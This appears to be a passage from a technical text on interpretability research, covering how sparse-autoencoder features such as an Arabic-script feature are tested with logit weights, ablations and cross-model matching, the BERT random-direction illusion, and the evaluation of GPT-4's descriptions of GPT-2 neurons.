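The part in brackets is the feature's list of logit weights, one for each vocabulary token. It doesn't depend on the text, so researchers need to compute it only once. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the team shifted each feature's logit weights to make their median zero.

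Suppose a token has a logit weight of 0.5 and the feature's activation is 6. The feature adds 3 to that token's logit, which multiplies its odds relative to a token with weight zero by e³, or about 20.

Most tokens in the vocabulary have logit weights near zero for A/1/3450. A small, separate group with much higher weights consists of Arabic characters and pieces of them. Two of these pieces are the bytes that often begin an Arabic letter. The feature should therefore make Arabic script more likely to come next.

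Bricken and colleagues gave three reasons why logit weights could overstate a feature's effect. First, the weights might be too small to matter. In the example above, a weight of 0.01 would raise the odds by only 6%. Second, other features might already have made Arabic tokens so unlikely that multiplying their odds by 20 still leaves a negligible chance. Third, L treats the rescaling in layer normalisation as fixed, but the rescaling depends on everything else the model has computed at that token.

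### Removing the feature token by token

Ablation addresses all three concerns because it runs the actual model on actual text. The team removed the feature from every token of a passage at once and recorded how the probability of each next token changed. Subtracting only fᵢdᵢ leaves the rest of the activations unchanged, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the weights were too small, if other features overwhelmed the effect, or if the approximation of layer normalisation were poor, the measured change would be tiny or wrong.

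The results appear on the text itself. An orange background marks tokens where the feature fires. An underline marks tokens whose probability changed, in one colour if the feature had helped to predict the token and another if it had made the prediction worse. The underline for an effect comes one token after the background, so if the feature fires on the second token and helps to predict the third, the second is orange and the third is underlined.

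In this model, each effect is easy to trace to its source. The neurons come after the only attention layer, so changing them at one token can affect only the prediction of the token right after it. In a deeper model, later attention layers could let the change affect other predictions too.

In one short passage, the feature fired on every token. Removing it made every Arabic-script token less likely and made a full stop more likely. Other examples had activations about half as strong and showed the same pattern with smaller changes. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

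The feature hurts the model's prediction at the full stop, as a feature for Arabic script should. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a feature that makes Arabic letters more likely has to make something else less likely.

This is strong evidence for the claimed effect, and it answers the three worries for the passages shown. The examples come from two levels of activation and all fit the label, but they don't show how rare exceptions are. Measuring how often removing the feature lowers the probability of an Arabic token that follows, and by how much, across all the tokens on which the feature fires would make the evidence stronger.

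### Forcing the feature on

The team also tested the feature on text where it would normally be inactive. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, because even a very weak model can continue that sequence. When they fixed A/1/3450 at the highest activation they had observed, the model produced Arabic script instead of more numbers.

The first Arabic token is the clearest evidence. Once it is in the text, the model is likely to continue in Arabic anyway, and other Arabic features can start to fire as well. The team described similar loops elsewhere in the same model, such as a base64 feature that makes base64 tokens more likely, which then make it fire again. A long run of Arabic is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests.

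The feature's maximum activation is also an extreme value to use on a list of numbers, so the evidence that the feature matters on real text still comes from the ablations.

### Looking for the same thing in neurons

The Arabic-script feature might just duplicate a single neuron that already responds to Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues checked for this in three ways. First, they searched the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron. Only one neuron's top 20 included any Arabic script, in a single example, and 18 of the other 19 were in English.

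Next, the team looked at the feature's direction. It gives 27 neurons a weight of at least 0.1, positive or negative, and the three largest weights are all negative, so no single neuron dominates. But the 27 neurons could cancel each other out and leave something close to one neuron's activity, so they also looked for the neuron whose activations best matched the feature's. That was neuron 489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic made up only a small fraction of its examples, and many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian or Korean.

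Someone who examined only the neurons would probably never have guessed that this model treats Arabic script separately. Most features in a similar model also seem to be spread across many neurons. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, trained an SAE on another one-layer model, and Bricken and colleagues published his replication alongside their own results. One neuron was enough to describe about 4% of the SAE's features well, two to ten neurons were enough for another 4%, and the remaining 92% used many neurons.

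Neurons can still help explain a model. Arora and colleagues asked how many units it takes to describe a computation, and found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features. A small set of neurons could describe a computation even if none of them had a label as simple as "Arabic script".

### A matching feature in a second model

The team then trained a second transformer, B, on the same data with the same settings but a different random starting point, and trained a new SAE on it. The new feature whose activations best matched those of A/1/3450 over 40,960,000 tokens was B/1/1334, with a correlation of 0.91. It also fires on Arabic script, and is more specific than A/1/3450 at low activations.

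The logit weights of the two features had a correlation of only 0.23, although Arabic tokens have high weights in both models. The correlation is low because most of the vocabulary is not Arabic, and the weights of those other tokens are small and largely unrelated between the models. The team suspects that these small weights are interference, a side effect of storing many features in few neurons.

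An even stranger pair of features, one from each model, fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, where a full stop always follows. The activations of the two features have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Only the full stop, the one token that matters here, has a high weight in both models, and averaging over the whole vocabulary hides this agreement.

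The team scored each activation by multiplying it by the logit weight of the token that actually came next, which gives more weight to effects that occur in real text. If a feature has activation 4 and the next token's weight is 0.5, the score is 2. Over many tokens, these scores were about as similar between the models as the activations were. This supports the idea that matched features help predict the same tokens.

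The match makes it unlikely that A/1/3450 is an accident of one training run. It is weaker evidence that the feature belongs to the model and not to the text, because both models learned from the same text. It also doesn't show that the SAE's other features would recur in another run. Their median correlation with the best match in B was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the model and the data fixed and changed only the SAE's random starting point. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. The type of SAE that Bricken and colleagues used was more stable than the newer type, but whether an SAE's features are the model's own units is a separate question.

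### When the proxy is wrong

The team repeated most of these tests on features for DNA, Hebrew script and base64. The features' correlations with their proxies vary widely, but each feature has a close match in the second model.

| Feature | Correlation with proxy | Correlation with match in model B | Main sources of disagreement with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.8 | 0.92 | Proxy rejects DNA with spaces or punctuation |
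| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Other features cover "al-" and first pieces of characters; proxy rejects punctuation |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 | Another feature covers first pieces of characters; proxy rejects spaces and punctuation |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | Proxy accepts hexadecimal; another feature covers single digits |

The base64 feature matches a feature from a separately trained model far better than it matches its own proxy, so its poor result in the proxy column may be due to a flawed proxy rather than a poor feature.

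The base64 proxy treats a string as random characters, each with a probability of 1/64. Hexadecimal, another way of writing data, uses only the digits and the letters A to F, which are all base64 characters. Suppose the token "4F" makes up one in 100,000 tokens of the training data. Under the base64 assumption, its probability is 1/64², or about 1 in 4,100, which is 24 times higher. The proxy is therefore positive (log 24 ≈ 3.2) even in a hexadecimal string. The model has a different feature for hexadecimal, A/1/3817.

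This can greatly lower a correlation. Suppose a perfect base64 feature fires on 1,000 tokens, all base64, and the proxy accepts those tokens along with 6,000 hexadecimal ones. Measured against the proxy, the feature's specificity is 100% and its sensitivity is 1/7. By the approximation above, the correlation is √(1/7), or 0.38. A feature with no errors could therefore get the same correlation as the real one.

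A/1/2357, the feature in the table, doesn't cover all base64 text. It fires mainly on letters, so "letters in base64" would be a better label, and a second feature, A/1/2364, fires on digits. Tokenization explains why the model would separate them. The tokenizer usually joins adjacent digits into one token, so the token after a single digit probably won't begin with a digit. The digit feature gives digits much lower logit weights, as this explanation predicts.

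A third base64 feature, A/1/1544, seemed to fire at random until the team decoded the strings it fired on. Unlike the other two features' strongest examples, its strongest examples encoded ordinary text. No proxy written in advance would have tested for this distinction, because nobody had thought of it.

For DNA, the feature and the proxy were compared on random examples where they disagreed. In all but two, the feature was indicating DNA that the proxy had missed, such as "TGG AGT", which contains a space. The feature also fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the DNA letters begin. Removing the feature made the letters that followed harder to predict, so its activation there was useful to the model, even if the punctuation arguably isn't DNA.

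In another case, the proxy was positive but the feature did not fire. The text was DNA, and the feature started firing on the next token. This is a real miss, but it suggests that the feature may need a few letters before it fires, which is a fairly harmless limitation.

Someone who already believes the label may excuse every error when reading the disagreements, much as the curve team attributed many of the unexpected firings to faint curves. The "5'-TCT" case is more convincing than a judgement by eye because the ablation provides a second measurement. Anyone can check the disagreements about hexadecimal or Unicode blocks.

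### Why the output is separate evidence

Feature A/1/3450 fires on Arabic script and also makes Arabic script more likely. SAE training never uses W_down, W_unembed or the model's predictions, so this agreement between what the feature fires on and what it promotes has to come from the model.

Bricken and colleagues used a control to see how much structure the text alone can supply. They shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of the trained transformer, which kept the same values but erased what the model had learned. Then they trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations.

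Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognisable context, such as computer code, and the team could not find sensible labels for them.

They also scored the features automatically. A language model, Claude, wrote a description of each feature from examples and then used the description to predict the feature's activations on new text. The shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the trained model's, because single-token features, such as one for "file", are trivial to describe and predict. Without the single-token features, the trained model's features scored higher, and the shuffled model's did about as well as polysemantic neurons.

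The result was different when Claude had to judge, from the same descriptions, which tokens a feature would promote. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's features, 53% for its neurons and 50% for the shuffled model's features, the same as guessing. So a good description of when a feature fires can come from the text alone, but without training, those descriptions didn't predict the feature's output.

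For A/1/3450, this makes the logit weights and ablations more important than the 81% and 0.74 figures. Script is almost a property of individual tokens, so the pattern could survive even in a network that does nothing useful with it.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in larger models, the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, SAEs on randomised models got automated scores similar to those on trained models, especially in the larger models. The paper cites the one-layer study as a case where automated scores did separate the two, but that study's appendix reports a higher median score for the shuffled model than for the trained one.

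The kind of feature did differ. In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, while those in randomised models mostly fired on one or a few. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) directly compared features from a trained Pythia model with those from a randomised copy and found little similarity, even at the same layer.

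Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version, they let each feature's direction move only slightly from a random starting point. On the model Gemma 2 2B, these partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on automated descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on a benchmark of targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The second result is more worrying because it involves effects on the output. An average score on such a benchmark can't replace checking that a particular feature promotes the tokens its label predicts.

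### Chosen features in a small model

The results for these four hand-picked features show that an SAE can find features that pass all these tests, but they don't show how many of the other 4,092 would.

Bricken and colleagues also examined a broader sample. One author scored 162 features and neurons at different levels of activation, without knowing which were which. The score was out of 14 and partly reflected whether the promoted tokens fit the label. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that the scorer couldn't suggest any label. This is good evidence that the SAE's features are usually easier to understand than neurons, although it rests on one person's judgement. The test also used no proxies, so it provides little evidence about how often the typical feature misses text that fits its label.

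The model's single layer is a more serious limitation. Here the feature's contribution reaches the logits through three matrix steps, and the ablations confirm the resulting prediction. In a deeper model, a feature can also act through features in later layers, and the short formula omits those indirect effects. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied a weight-based approach to the multilayer models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and also used ablations as a check. They found that what they could learn about a feature from the weights depended on its depth in the model.

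A preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows how misleading the simple reading can be. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five features that had similar firing examples and promoted similar tokens. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given question when suppressed. The researchers asked a language model to rank the features by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer, then scored that feature's position from 0 (first) to 1 (last). Random ordering would average 0.5.

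With firing examples alone, the score was 0.457. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes improved it only to 0.446. Adding the later features that each one connects to instead lowered it to 0.381, and using both lowered it to 0.355.

In one of these groups, two features both fired on "green" and promoted words for green. When the model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing one of them changed its answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature connected mainly to later features for the hexadecimal colour codes used on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed that feature, the model gave the code for blue.

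## BERT neurons whose meaning changes with the text collection

Most tests of the Arabic-script feature used the same kind of text the model was trained on. But a label that fits every example in one collection of text can be wrong for examples in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this problem when studying BERT, a Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers.

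The researchers picked neuron 221 in BERT's last layer and read the sentences that gave it the highest values. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of a song, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In a collection of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who read only the Quora sentences would probably have labelled the neuron "song titles".

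### Neurons, random directions and random sentences

To find out how common this was, the team ran 624,712 sentences through BERT: 164,246 from Quora, 58,645 from the Wikipedia passages, 203,736 from a wider sample of Wikipedia and 198,085 from novels. BERT puts a marker in front of each sentence, and the team used the final layer's 768 numbers at that marker as a summary of the sentence. Each of these numbers is a "neuron" here. A random direction is a list of 768 random weights. A sentence's activation in that direction is the sum of its 768 numbers, each multiplied by the matching weight.

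The researchers then read sentences in sets of ten, with two people reading each set. A set held the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, the ten that most activated a random direction, or ten drawn at random. The readers knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. A pattern could be any property that at least three of the ten sentences shared, such as subject, wording or length.

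| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both readers found a pattern | Neither did | Readers split | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 | 2 | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 | 6.89 |
| At random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 | 11 | 5.05 |

Across the four collections, the team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

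In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the BERT study gives no confidence intervals. The counts imply 95% intervals of roughly 61–91% for neurons, 66–91% for random directions and 6–31% for random sets. So the study can't rule out a moderate difference between neurons and random directions, but both clearly produce more patterns than chance.

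The random directions are the most important part of the design because they show that a coherent set of top examples is no evidence that a direction is a unit of the model. There is no reason to think that BERT uses a randomly generated direction, yet the top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons. Calling neuron 221 polysemantic and giving it three labels doesn't help either, because one could do the same for almost any random direction.

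### Earlier results in image networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already made the same observation in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They collected the images that most strongly activated single units in two image classifiers, then did the same for random directions. In both cases, the images in each set resembled one another. One set, for instance, contained handwritten digits with the same kind of loop. They concluded that single units were no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

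Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested that conclusion more strictly in *Network Dissection*. They used images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts appears. For each unit in a layer of 256, they compared the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% with each concept's regions. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the area the two shared was more than 4% of the total area they covered. The team then rotated the layer, replacing its 256 units with 256 random combinations of them that carry exactly the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

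The two results are compatible because the overlap score falls when a unit misses part of a concept, while the unit's top images can't show what it misses. Units can therefore differ from random directions even when their top examples look equally good. The threshold of 0.04 is low, though, so a unit that passes it may still be a poor detector.

### Why random directions look meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave three causes: the collections differ from one another, BERT places similar sentences close together, and people see patterns that aren't there. An invented model that represents each sentence with only two numbers can show how the first two causes combine.

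| Collection | Cluster of similar sentences | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Direction (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Meanings of songs | 5 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Questions | School mathematics | 2 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Encyclopedia | Dated events | 3 | −2 | 0.2 |
| Encyclopedia | Census figures | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The top sentences for neuron 1 are about songs in the first collection and dated events in the second. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), which stands in for a random one, they are about mathematics in the first collection and census figures in the second. All four lists are coherent because the cluster furthest along a direction fills the whole list. Merging the collections wouldn't solve the problem, because songs would fill the list for neuron 1 and the dated events wouldn't appear.

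There is good evidence that the collections differ. A simple linear classifier could usually tell from BERT's numbers which collection a sentence came from.

The evidence for clusters is weaker. The team compared how close the top sentences were to each other with how close each one was to its nearest neighbours in the collection. They scored the match between the two on a scale where 1 means identical. Sets with a pattern averaged 0.026 and sets without one averaged 0.010. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but both scores are very low. The team's conclusion that the patterns come primarily from clusters is stronger than these scores justify.

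As for the readers, one reported about 0.56 patterns per set and another reported 1.6.

A few odd sentences also fill many of the top-ten places. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest took 48% of them, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the team removed the most distant 1%, and then 10%.

Some of BERT's neurons do have a consistent relationship with particular words across text collections. The team divided each neuron's activations into five bands, from lowest to highest, and counted how often common words appeared in each. In a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs, this happened in all four collections, which would almost never occur by chance. These words were mostly very common.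 The frequency of "can", for example, changed steadily along 120 neurons. These stable trends span the whole range of activations, and a neuron's ten top sentences are unlikely to reveal them because each sentence shares many other properties with its neighbours.

### What carries over to SAE features

The "neurons" in this study are positions in the vector BERT uses to summarize a sentence, to which many parts of the network contribute. Most of the debate about neurons concerns a different kind. The neurons that Arora and colleagues found to be as sparse a basis as SAE features, for example, sit inside a layer and each apply their own nonlinear function, so the BERT result provides little evidence about them.

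SAE features differ from BERT's neurons in two further ways. Training selects the features' directions so that a few of them can reconstruct each activation, while no comparable process selects BERT's 768 positions. An SAE feature is also inactive on most text, so a reader can sample from everything that activates it. A BERT position has some value for every sentence, so the ten sentences with the highest values are a tiny fraction of the total.

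Korznikov and colleagues ran something close to the random-direction control on SAEs. In one version, they fixed the encoder at random values, so a random direction and a learned threshold decided when each feature fired. They then tested whether a short description of the feature could predict which texts made it fire. About 30% of these features scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5 and fully trained SAEs averaged 0.90. Random directions can look interpretable here too, but far less often than trained features. This difference may be visible partly because the test included texts on which the feature did not fire. Partly random SAEs from the same study scored nearly as well as the fully trained ones.

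The lesson about top examples does carry over to output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examined features whose top texts contained disclaimers, such as a chatbot noting that it is an AI. Steering with them also brought out a second style, a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another. Suppressing three features together wrecked the model's answers on unrelated tasks, while control changes of the same size in random directions did not.

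### The same Serbian sentence in two alphabets

Switching to a different text collection changes many things at once, including subject, style and sentence length. Serbian allows a cleaner test, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a program can convert one into the other without loss. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used this to change the script while keeping every word the same.

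Karne took 300 sentences from news, textbooks and travel guides, each in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Each version also had a paraphrase, which native speakers checked, and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Karne ran Gemma 3 27B on these texts, using an SAE with 16,384 features at every layer, and recorded which features fired on the last token of each text.

The measure of similarity was Jaccard overlap, the number of features that fire on both texts divided by the number that fire on at least one. If features 1, 2, 3 and 4 fire on one text and features 3, 4 and 5 fire on another, the texts share two of five features, so the overlap is 0.4.

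Changing only the script left an average overlap of 0.73 across layers. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, which differ in language, script and wording, had an overlap of 0.57 at the best layer and about 0.34 on average across layers, compared with an average of 0.13 for unrelated sentences, so many features evidently respond to something that translation preserves.

Karne then tested whether individual labels were accurate. The test used features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. A language model had labeled each feature from its top examples, and Karne kept only the features whose labels described content rather than language or form. If such a feature tracks content, it should also fire on the other versions of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it did not.

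| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

The same features were inactive 77–97% of the time on unrelated sentences, so they do respond to Serbian content, but less reliably. In Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model Karne tested, the miss rate for Serbian Cyrillic reached 58.2%.

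The gap between Serbian and the other two languages arises partly because Karne chose features that had already fired on the English and Russian versions of the sentence, which favours those languages. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is more convincing. Selecting on Russian should, if anything, favour Cyrillic, yet the features failed to fire on Cyrillic more often. Karne suggests that the model saw less Serbian Cyrillic in training, which is plausible, but the study had no access to the training data.

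A bigger problem with reading these figures as errors in the labels is that only some of the misses count against a label. A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin but not in Serbian Cyrillic, which is a real miss. Another, labeled "social media platforms", fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic versions of a sentence about how well tigers climb and swim, but not on the Serbian Latin version. Going by its label, it shouldn't have fired on any version, so the Serbian Latin result is correct and the other three are mistakes. Karne's filter checked that each label described some content, not that the content was in the sentence. The percentages therefore measure how consistently a feature fires across versions of a sentence.

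Recording only the last token can also miss earlier activity. The "Olympic athletes" feature may have fired on the Cyrillic word for "skier" and stopped by the end of the sentence. Another feature may also have fired instead, as happened with the Arabic "al-". Checking every token and which features did fire would help to separate these explanations.

### Choosing examples and controls

A better procedure starts with examples from the whole range of activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model writes a feature's description from up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero range. A second language model then tests the description on separate articles, using up to 50 examples where the feature fires and 50 where it doesn't. A harder version of the test takes the examples where the feature doesn't fire from places where a feature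 with a similar direction does, which penalises descriptions that are too broad.

The examples should also come from several collections, with a separate list for each, because the collection with the strongest activations would otherwise dominate a combined list. As Shi and colleagues note, other collections can refute a label that fits only one of them, but they don't show whether the model uses the direction. Controlled rewrites such as Karne's are useful when a researcher suspects that one property, such as script, is causing the result.

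Readers should see examples for random directions mixed in with the real ones, without knowing which are which. For an SAE feature, a fair control is a random direction with a threshold that makes it fire about as often as the feature. If readers can label the random directions just as easily, their label for the feature is not evidence that the feature is special.

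## GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons

In the BERT study, two people had to read every set of ten sentences, which isn't practical for a whole model. GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, has 307,200 neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4, a much larger model, do the reading, and published a description and a score for every neuron. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, then tested 300 of the best-scoring descriptions and found that they were often wrong.

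### How GPT-4 wrote and scored a description

The method uses GPT-4 twice. First, GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation on each token, and writes a short description, such as "days of the week". Then GPT-4 acts as a simulator. It gets only the description and ten texts, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predicted activations s over all tokens in the ten texts:

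r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. The score depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their scale, so if the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, a simulator that predicts 0, 0, 2 and 0 scores a perfect 1.

Five of the ten texts are among those that activate the neuron most strongly, and the other five are random. In their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain that neurons fire too rarely for a purely random sample to be representative.

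Bills and colleagues also devised a score based on the model's output. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. Then they compared this shift with the shift from fixing the neuron at its average value:

score = 1 − (shift with predicted activations) / (shift with average activation)

If replacing a neuron's activations with the predicted ones shifts the model's output probabilities by 0.02, and replacing them with their average shifts the probabilities by 0.08, the score is 0.75. This score takes a lot of computation, so the team mostly used the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. The correlation measures how well a description predicts when a neuron fires, but doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the output.

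Most descriptions scored poorly. The average in layer 10 was 0.147. The team also searched that layer for directions that GPT-4 could describe well, adjusting each direction to raise its score, and reached an average of 0.718. Because the search optimised the score, the higher average doesn't show that GPT-2 uses those directions.

About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, this means that, by GPT-4's assessment, the description accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations. OpenAI also warned that even these descriptions might fail on unfamiliar text, and that they don't establish what effect the neuron has. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences.

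### Does the neuron fire if and only if the description applies?

Huang and colleagues drew 300 of the 1,700 neurons at random. They interpreted each description as the claim that the neuron fires on a text if and only if the text fits the description. The description "years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2001" and "the year before 2002", but not "pizza".

Each half of the claim needs its own test set. For the "if" half, the language model GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the description covers and wrote a sentence around each one. The neuron should fire on all 20. For the "only if" half, the team searched a large text collection for words on which the neuron fires, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covers them. The description should cover all of these words. The team checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

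| Question | Measure of the description | Measure of the neuron | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the description applies, how often does the neuron fire? | Precision | Sensitivity | 0.64 |
| When the neuron fires, how often does the description apply? | Recall | Specificity | 0.50 |

The two sets of names look reversed because Huang and colleagues treat the description as a detector of the neuron's firing. Sensitivity and specificity, as used so far, measure how well the neuron detects the property. The numbers are the same either way.

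The F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), averaged 0.56 for GPT-4's descriptions and 0.00 for descriptions paired with random neurons. But even these neurons, the best-explained 0.6%, didn't fire on about a third of the texts their descriptions cover, and about half of their firings were on text the descriptions don't cover.

The test counts any activation above zero as firing, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowers the score as much as a strong one does. Weighting firings by their size, as the curve team did, might raise the score above 0.50.

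Not all the unexpected firings were faint. One neuron had the description "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the team replaced each adjective in its test sentences with an opposite, so that "a negligible impact" became "a drastic impact", the distribution of the neuron's activations stayed similar. The team inspected 100 descriptions with unexpected firings and found at least six where the neuron also fired on the opposite of what was described.

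Another neuron, described as "days of the week", responded to days only when they followed the word "on". It also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" in that position, so its real trigger seems to involve the preposition. In most of the cases the team inspected, however, the unexpected activations formed a coherent group unrelated to the description, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

Some descriptions are too vague to test reliably. For example, "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. A neuron that fires only on periods would have a sensitivity of 100% if question marks are excluded and much less if they are included. More than 30% of the published descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which is similarly vague. Some of the apparent misses may therefore come from how GPT-3.5 read the descriptions, even though the team removed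 the ambiguous sentences they noticed.

### How a wrong description can get a high score

Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1. Huang and colleagues illustrate how the two can differ with a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001".

The five top texts all contain "2000", so the description predicts them correctly. The five random texts expose the mistake only if at least one of them contains "2001". If a share p of all texts contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. If p is 0.1%, that is about 0.5%, so the wrong description gets a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues' first test set is instead sampled from sentences that fit the description. About half of them would contain "2001", so the precision would be about 0.50.

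The research group EleutherAI describes a similar case, a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it fits every text on which the feature fires. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most evaluations can miss descriptions that are too broad because they compare a description only with the inputs that activate the neuron most.

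The −0.1 is weaker evidence than it looks because every neuron in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, and differences within such a narrow range may be mostly noise. The result suggests that the score can't rank the best descriptions, but a description scoring 0.9 may still be better than one scoring 0.1.

There is good reason to suspect that these scores are noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same SAE features several times, each time with a new random draw of activating examples from the same collection. They then estimated the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. For scores based on simulated activations, that share was effectively zero in both models they tested (−0.02 and −0.05). The average score over many features looked stable, which hid the noise in individual scores.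 If scores for GPT-2's neurons are similarly noisy, some of the top 0.6% scored that high only because of the ten texts they were tested on.

A score can also depend little on the description. Suppose a top text has activations 0, 0, 8 and 0, and a random text has four zeros. Predicting 1 for every token in the top text and 0 for every token in the random one gives a correlation of 0.38, even though these predictions require no knowledge of what the neuron responds to.

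Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested this kind of shortcut on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. OpenAI's files list the five top texts first, and a rule that used only this order averaged 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, which used the descriptions. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, which inflates its score somewhat, but a rule that ignores the descriptions shouldn't be competitive with simulations that use them.

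Chen found a similar leak in a newer method called fuzzing, in which a model sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether they match the label. In stored tests of SAE features from GPT-2 small, texts where the feature was inactive had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted marks, given the number in the inactive texts, reached an accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838.

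The labels do contain some information, however. When Chen cut texts at random points to remove clues about position, a different simulator scored an average of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best score from a rule that ignores the label.

### Giving a neuron its value from another sentence

The second half of Huang and colleagues' study tests whether the model uses the neuron. Its method, the interchange intervention, gives a neuron the value it takes on a different input:

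1. Run the model on a source text, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on a base text, "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to the recorded value.
3. Read the next token.

The unedited model must answer both texts correctly. If the neuron carries the year, the edited model should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task. Unlike zeroing, the edit uses a value the neuron takes on a real text, although that value may be unusual in the other text. Researchers also use this technique to move the whole state of an attention head from one prompt to another.

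A neuron can match its description and still fail the second test. A neuron described as "years" might have an activation of 4 on every year and 0 on everything else. It would pass the if-and-only-if test perfectly, but replacing its activation on one year with its activation on another would change nothing, since both are 4. To pass the second test, its activation must depend on *which* year the word is, not just whether it is a year.

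The year example only illustrates the method. The experiments covered six concepts, with two tasks for each. About 27% of the GPT-2 XL descriptions fall under one of these concepts.

| Concept | Share of descriptions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres; compare two years |
| Verbs | 9% | Form the past tense; tell transitive from intransitive verbs |
| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital; name a landmark's city |
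| Names of people | 1% | Choose the right pronoun; name a person's office |
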